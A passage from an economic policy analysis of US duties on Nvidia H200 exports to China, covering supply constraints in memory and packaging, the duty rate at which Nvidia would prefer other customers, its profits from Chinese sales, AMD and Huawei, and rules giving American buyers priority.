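A manufacturer can use up smuggled rare earths in a few weeks, but an H200 needs software, repairs and electricity for years. Independent repair firms in China can partly replace Nvidia's support, but a large cluster is hard to conceal because it needs so much electricity. At the power use estimated earlier, 100,000 H200s need a site of about 169 megawatts, while 1,000 need only 1.7 megawatts and could run in an ordinary commercial building. Even so, an outside observer who spots a large cluster can't tell whether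 duty was paid on its chips.

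## How Nvidia divides scarce capacity between taxed and untaxed customers

Even if every exporter paid the duty, the number of chips reaching China would depend on how Nvidia divides its output among customers. Nvidia cannot meet demand, so a new chip for a taxed customer takes memory and factory time that could go into a chip for an untaxed one. Under a duty, Chinese buyers may pay more for the same number of chips, or Nvidia may earn less on them. Fewer chips will reach China only if Nvidia gains more by making chips for other customers.

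### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI accelerator needs three scarce inputs: silicon wafers, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. TSMC makes the processor on a wafer, then packages it beside stacks of HBM on a shared base, using a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). The memory comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which PC Gamer describes as the only companies that make it. A shortage of any one input limits the number of finished chips.

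In August 2026 Nvidia forecast that its revenue would grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028, the year to January 2028, although its customers' plans suggested it would double. Kress called the forecast "a supply-constrained outlook" and expected the bottleneck to last at least until the end of that year, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). In November Nvidia raised the forecast to 75%, citing rising demand and more support from its suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

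Memory shows the clearest signs of shortage of any input. Nvidia's commitments to buy it had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Rising memory prices are the main reason Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter ending January 2027. On forecast revenue of $130 billion, that drop amounts to about $4 billion of extra cost.

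Nvidia's total supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. At that quarter's production costs, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of output. Kerravala reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia does not publish how many wafers or CoWoS packages it has reserved, so outsiders cannot tell which is scarcer.

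The H200 has more in common with Blackwell than with Vera Rubin, the system built around Nvidia's newest chips.

| Input | H200 | Blackwell B300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 5–4 nanometre | 4 nanometre | 3 nanometre |
| Packaging | Older CoWoS | CoWoS-L | CoWoS-L |
| Memory | 141 gigabytes of HBM3E | 288 gigabytes of HBM3E | HBM4 |

A B300 uses about as much memory as two H200s. It also uses roughly twice the wafer area, because it joins two large processor dies and the H200 has only one.

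### When Chinese buyers would pay more than Nvidia asks

Suppose Nvidia charges $27,000 for an H200 and has fewer chips than Chinese companies want at that price. If every buyer who gets one would have paid $60,000, the duty can rise to 122% before any of them drops out. A 25% duty raises the price to $33,750, but Nvidia sells the same number of chips and still receives $27,000 for each. The buyers pay the whole duty, or it comes out of the profits of resellers who used to buy at $27,000 and sell for more.

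In January 2026, Chinese companies had probably ordered about three chips for every one Nvidia had in stock. Many of those orders may have been inflated, but any queue suggests that the price was too low to balance supply and demand. Nvidia also adjusts its prices slowly. Memory became much more expensive during 2026, but the price increases meant to cover it take effect only in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027.

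Nvidia could instead raise its own price to $60,000 and keep the extra money, but a duty prevents this because buyers who owe the government $6,750 can pay Nvidia that much less. So a duty that costs Nvidia nothing today may still reduce what it could earn a year later.

### When the chips already exist

If a vendor has a fixed stock to sell, such as the H20s that Nvidia wrote down in 2025, and already charges the highest price at which all of it will sell, the vendor bears the duty itself and still sells every chip. Customs charges the duty on the price before duty, so if a buyer will pay at most $60,000 including duty, Nvidia keeps $30,000 at a duty of 100% and $12,000 at 400%.

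The duty reduces sales from such a stock only if another customer offers more than Nvidia would keep after the duty. The market for new H200s outside China is fairly small. In the quarter to October 2025, when US rules barred H200 exports to China, the whole Hopper generation brought in about $2 billion, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. At $27,000 each, that would be about 74,000 chips. At that pace, customers outside China would take about two years to buy the 600,000 H200s that were in Hong Kong in November 2026.

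A large price cut might sell them faster. According to Longport, Kress said in November 2025 that customers were also fully using older generations, including Hopper and the even older Ampere. But a cloud company with limited electricity has good reason to install newer chips. Nvidia estimates its revenue from a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $18 billion with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, and customers pay more because the newer systems do far more work with the same power. If Nvidia had to cut the price to $13,500 to clear a large stock elsewhere, it would keep selling to Chinese buyers at $60,000 until the duty exceeded 344%.

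### When Nvidia can make something else

A duty has much more effect on chips that Nvidia has not yet made. Let *P* be the most that a Chinese buyer will pay for an H200, including the duty, and *c* the cost of making it. Let *m* be the profit Nvidia would earn by using the same scarce input in chips for untaxed customers. At a duty of *t*, Nvidia does better in China as long as

*P* ÷ (1 + *t*) − *c* > *m*.

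Let *V* = *m* + *c*. This is the price before duty at which an H200 is exactly as profitable as the alternative. The inequality becomes *P* ÷ (1 + *t*) > *V*, and the duty at which Nvidia has no preference, the switch point, is

*t\** = *P* ÷ *V* − 1.

If *P* is $60,000 and *V* is $30,000, the switch point is 100%.

| Duty | Nvidia would keep per chip sold in China | Nvidia's choice | Duty collected per chip | Nvidia's loss per chip compared with no duty |
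|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | $60,000 | Sell to China | – | – |
| 25% | $48,000 | Sell to China | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 50% | $40,000 | Sell to China | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 100% | $30,000 | No preference | up to $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 200% | $20,000 | Sell elsewhere | $0 | $30,000 |
| 400% | $12,000 | Sell elsewhere | $0 | $30,000 |

Nvidia loses at most $30,000, because above the switch point it gives up a $60,000 sale but gains the equivalent of a $30,000 one. Counting the full $60,000 as lost would double the estimated loss. The table also shows a conflict between revenue and deterrence, since the treasury earns most from a duty just below 100%, which deters nobody, and nothing from one that moves all the chips elsewhere.

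#### An estimate for the H200 and the B300

The $30,000 is only a round number, but earlier figures give a rough estimate of *V*. An American server with eight B300s cost $550,000 in April 2026. If a server costs 1.64 times as much as its chips, each B300 sells for about $42,000, and at a 75% margin Nvidia earns about $31,400 on it. An H200 uses 49% as much memory as a B300, so Nvidia would earn about $15,400 by using that memory in B300s instead. Adding the H200's estimated production cost of $7,560 gives a *V* of about $23,000.

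| Most that the Chinese buyer will pay, including duty | Switch point if *V* is $23,000 |
|---|---:|
| $27,000, the reported price of a licensed chip | 17% |
| $33,750, the same price plus a 25% duty | 47% |
| $60,000, the figure in the example | 161% |
| $67,300, the university purchase of October 2026 | 193% |

If Chinese companies would not have paid more than $27,000, the current 25% duty would already have given Nvidia a reason to make B300s instead. The mainland resale prices suggest that at least some would have paid far more, in which case the duty would have to be well above 100% to give Nvidia that reason. But those prices came from a market with very few chips, and a million more H200s would have lowered them.

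*V* also depends on how reliably the untaxed customers pay. Chinese companies had to pay for H200s in full and in advance, while Nvidia gives some large customers elsewhere extended payment terms. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories, and it expects demand from laboratories that it supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business in the next fiscal year. If Nvidia expected 5% of the money owed on such sales to go unpaid, a *V* of $30,000 would fall to $28,500 and the switch point would rise from 100% to 111%.

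#### Exports above the switch point

Some Chinese buyers would pay more for a chip than others, so exports would probably shrink gradually above the switch point, with the remaining chips going to the companies that will pay the most.

Suppose that the volume cap holds exports at 1 million H200s, that the last buyer served would pay $60,000, and that the highest bidder would pay $100,000, with the others spread evenly between them. If Nvidia compares the price of each chip with a *V* of $30,000, exports remain at 1 million up to a duty of 100%. They fall to 625,000 at 150% and 250,000 at 200%, and drop below 100,000 only above 220%. (Nvidia might hold back some chips even without a duty, to keep the Chinese price high.)

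At 200%, the duty removes three quarters of the exports, but a single wealthy buyer could still get enough chips for two clusters of 100,000 chips each. A limit on chips per buyer would address that problem better.

The capacity that Nvidia moves away from taxed customers could also go to buyers outside the United States. Nvidia's sales outside the largest cloud companies were $47.5 billion in the quarter to October, almost triple the figure a year earlier, and these customers include cloud companies in Malaysia, India and other countries. If one of them rents its chips to a Chinese developer, the duty has only moved the cluster abroad. The November 2026 rule on remote access restricts such rentals above its threshold, so a duty's effectiveness would depend on that rule even when Nvidia responds as the government hopes.

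### Whether H200s take chips from American buyers

Nvidia can shift capacity between the H200 and other chips only if they share a bottleneck, and politicians in Washington began arguing about this as soon as the Commerce Department allowed the exports. In a letter of January 14, 2026, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, warned that the exports could deprive American buyers of memory. The H200 and Blackwell systems such as the GB300 both use HBM3E memory, and all three companies that make it expected shortages to last through 2026. Reported Chinese orders exceeded Nvidia's stock by about 1.3 million H200s, and Nvidia would have had to make those chips with memory that American buyers could use.

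Those 1.3 million extra H200s would need as much HBM3E as about 640,000 B300s. Moolenaar expected the shortage to limit the number of export licences, according to Bloomberg Law's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). But by May the US government had approved buyers for up to about 1 million chips in total, so memory does not seem to have limited the licences much.

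In CSIS's *Export Controls*, by contrast, trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues that Nvidia has no practical way to shift production between the H200 and Vera Rubin, because they use different TSMC processes, packaging and memory. On this view, stopping H200 exports would idle factory lines without giving American customers any more of the newest chips. Nvidia also said it could fill all approved H200 orders without affecting other products or customers, Finviz reported.

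Howell is right that TSMC cannot simply put a Vera Rubin order on a line set up for H200s. But Howell compares the H200 only with Vera Rubin, not Blackwell, which was Nvidia's main product until the second half of 2026 and uses the same type of memory as the H200. Moolenaar's argument is therefore much stronger for 2026 than Howell allows. It weakens as Nvidia's production moves to Vera Rubin, which Nvidia expected to provide about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October.

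Even then, the supply chains may not stay separate. Memory makers have moved production from ordinary memory to HBM to serve the AI market, a shift that PC Gamer blames for the wider memory shortage. If they can do that, they can probably also convert HBM3E lines to HBM4, given enough time. Howell notes that Vera Rubin will require TSMC to restructure and expand its packaging capacity, so packaging lines are not permanently tied to one chip.

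Howell also writes that the 25% duty gives Nvidia an incentive to prioritize American sales. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that H200 exports involve no trade-off, unless Howell means American sales of the H200 itself.

Nvidia's statement is compatible with both sides because it covers only approved orders, not the 2 million chips that companies had requested. The H200s in stock already contained their memory, so exporting them left no less memory for other customers. The Chinese government was reportedly considering approving fewer than 200,000 chips, less than a third of Nvidia's stock. The conflict arises only with new production. TSMC had apparently made few extra H200s for China by November, since the stock in Hong Kong plus the chips already sold roughly equaled the 700,000 that Nvidia had in January.

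When capacity moves from China to untaxed customers, they gain about as much computing power as China loses. The memory from one H200 is enough for about half a B300, and half a B300 is worth about 0.8 H200s by memory speed or 1.7 by peak arithmetic speed. A government that cares about its lead over China therefore gains more from a duty that shifts capacity than from one that only leaves chips unsold.

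### What the Chinese sales are worth to Nvidia

Nvidia's Chinese data-centre sales were a very small part of its business in 2026. H200 sales to China were under $890 million in the quarter to July, less than 1% of data-centre revenue. Sales in the following quarter were $2.4 billion, or 2.1% of total revenue.

| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | Amount | Chinese Hopper sales as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
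| Revenue | $115.8 billion | 2.1% |
| Gross profit | $86.6 billion | 1.3% to 2.0% |
| Licensed Hopper sales to China | $2.4 billion | – |
| Estimated gross profit on those sales | $1.1 billion to $1.7 billion | – |

The lower profit estimate assumes that Nvidia bore the whole 25% duty, and the higher one assumes that it bore none. Both assume that production costs were 28% of the price.

Kress told investors in August that the Chinese shipments were reducing Nvidia's gross margin, then 75%. The margin would fall whether Nvidia absorbed the duty or passed it on through a higher price, so the decline doesn't show who bears the duty. A $27,000 chip that costs $7,560 to make has a margin of 72% without a duty and 47% if Nvidia absorbs a duty of $6,750. If Nvidia pays the duty as importer and adds it to the price, its revenue and costs both rise by $6,750, and the margin is 58% even though the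 buyer bears the full duty.

A much higher duty would also have cost Nvidia little. If Nvidia had halved its price to offset a 100% duty, it would have earned about $1.2 billion less on 89,000 chips than with no duty, or 1.5% of its $77.5 billion operating income. If it could have used the memory for B300s instead, the loss would have been about $360 million, or 0.5%.

Nvidia depends little on these sales, as its forecast for the next quarter shows. After the halt in shipments (also reported by Betz, 2026, in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*), Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion with no data-centre chip sales to China. The quarter has an extra week, but revenue per week would still rise by 4%.

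Other customers could probably absorb the capacity. Nvidia's revenue in the last three quarters of fiscal 2027 should be about $342 billion, including a forecast for one quarter. If customers want to double their purchases and Nvidia can supply only 75% more, unmet demand in fiscal 2028 would be at least $85 billion, three times the value of 1 million H200s at $27,000 each. Amazon's cloud business alone has agreed to install 2 million more Nvidia chips by mid-2028, as many as Chinese companies ordered in early 2026. Some of the unmet demand may be inflated, as the Chinese orders probably were.

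### AMD and vendors with spare capacity

A vendor with idle capacity gives up nothing by serving China, so *m* is zero and *V* is the cost of production. For a chip that costs $7,560 to make and sells for $27,000, the switch point rises from 17% to 257%. The same duty could therefore make a capacity-constrained vendor leave China while a competitor with spare capacity kept exporting.

AMD is the obvious candidate, since the duty and the licence rule both cover its MI325X. But AMD's accelerators use HBM from the same three companies, so the memory shortage limits it too. AMD's profit margin on older chips also appears much thinner. If the MI308s it sold for $390 million in late 2025 cost $360 million to make, as assumed earlier, the switch point for making more at the same price is only 8%, even with spare capacity. The true switch point is higher if the $360 million included other costs,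 such as cancelled orders, as it may have.

Those MI308 sales were about 4% of AMD's $10.3 billion revenue in the last quarter of 2025, almost twice the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from Hopper sales to China a year later. AMD therefore had somewhat more to lose from a high duty, although it was mostly filling old orders.

Nvidia could also end up with spare capacity. If investment in AI slowed and TSMC and the memory makers had capacity to spare, *V* would fall towards $7,560. Chinese buyers would probably pay less too, but at a price of $27,000 Nvidia would still export at any duty up to 257%. A duty set during a shortage would then deter far fewer sales, and officials would have to raise it just as vendors were losing other customers and lobbying hardest against it.

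### Research spending and Chinese rivals

Nvidia has long argued that losing China would hurt American technology. Huang estimated in November 2025 that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year. At a 72% margin, sales that large would bring in $36 billion in gross profit, about as much as Nvidia's annual operating expenses at their late-2026 rate.

A duty on older chips puts much less at risk than Huang's $50 billion. He was describing what Nvidia could sell if it could offer competitive products, and the ban on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips already prevents most of those sales. His figure is also revenue, not the difference in earnings. While Nvidia is short of memory, many of its sales in China would replace sales elsewhere.

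Nvidia also does not appear short of money for research. In the quarter to October, it spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. It could have replaced all of its estimated profit from China by returning about 6% less. The case for protecting research budgets is stronger for a smaller vendor that has spare factory capacity and few other buyers.

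The effect on Chinese chipmakers is a more serious objection. A high duty lets Huawei charge more, because buyers compare its chips with taxed H200s. But Huawei may not be able to sell many more chips, because US controls on memory and manufacturing equipment limit production. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) argued that these controls had kept Chinese factories from making key components at scale, and noted that Huawei's planned 910D used a less advanced process than the 910C.

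Huawei can still invest the extra profit. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply about 750,000 units of its two main AI chips, so each $1,000 that a duty lets Huawei add to the price would bring in $750 million a year. Over several years, that money could help it overcome the shortage that makes the duty effective. Huawei benefits from a ban on the H200 in the same way, and probably more, so this concern favors cheap exports over a ban.

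The memory shortage creates a similar dilemma, because American companies could relieve it by buying from Chinese memory makers, but that would finance the industry that Huawei needs for its own AI chips. In July 2026 Moolenaar and the Democratic congressman George Whitesides urged the Commerce Department not to authorise such purchases, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026).

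### Giving American buyers priority

A government that mainly worries about scarce chips leaving the country can put its own buyers first without a duty. The GAIN AI Act, a bill with bipartisan support in both houses of Congress, would make exporters certify, before selling advanced chips to China, that American customers have enough supply. The Senate included a version in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final law left it out. Moolenaar praised the Commerce Department in January 2026 for putting a similar requirement into the H200 licence rule.

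A duty gives American buyers limited priority. At 25%, a Chinese company can still outbid them if it will pay more than 1.25 times *V*. A strict priority rule would make new exports illegal as long as Americans are waiting for chips, regardless of the duty rate or the price offered. Nvidia expects its supply to fall short until at least January 2028, so a strict rule would amount to a ban on exporting newly made H200s for most of that time, though a government could still tax exports from surplus stock.

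The January rule is less strict than that. The Bureau of Industry and Security judges whether Chinese sales would delay American orders "taking into account normal lead times". If customers normally wait nine months during a shortage, an exporter could argue that a nine-month wait is no delay. The rule also protects only customers who will use the chips in the United States, so Nvidia could comply while filling Chinese orders ahead of European or Middle Eastern ones.

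The exporter's promise not to divert foundry capacity covers the factories that make processors but does not mention memory, the input that worried Moolenaar. A memory shortage counts only if it delays an American order, and proving that would require knowing how Nvidia would otherwise have used the memory. The Bureau says it will routinely check the certifications, but the evidence is mostly in Nvidia's production plans.

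Howell opposes such rules in principle because they put the government in charge of a private company's production. Howell compares them with US regulation of transport and telecommunications in the mid-twentieth century, which the government began to dismantle in the 1970s because markets gave better results. A duty interferes less, since Nvidia still chooses its customers. But officials would need a good estimate of *V* to know whether a given rate would change which customers it chooses, and Nvidia has a strong incentive to keep that number private.
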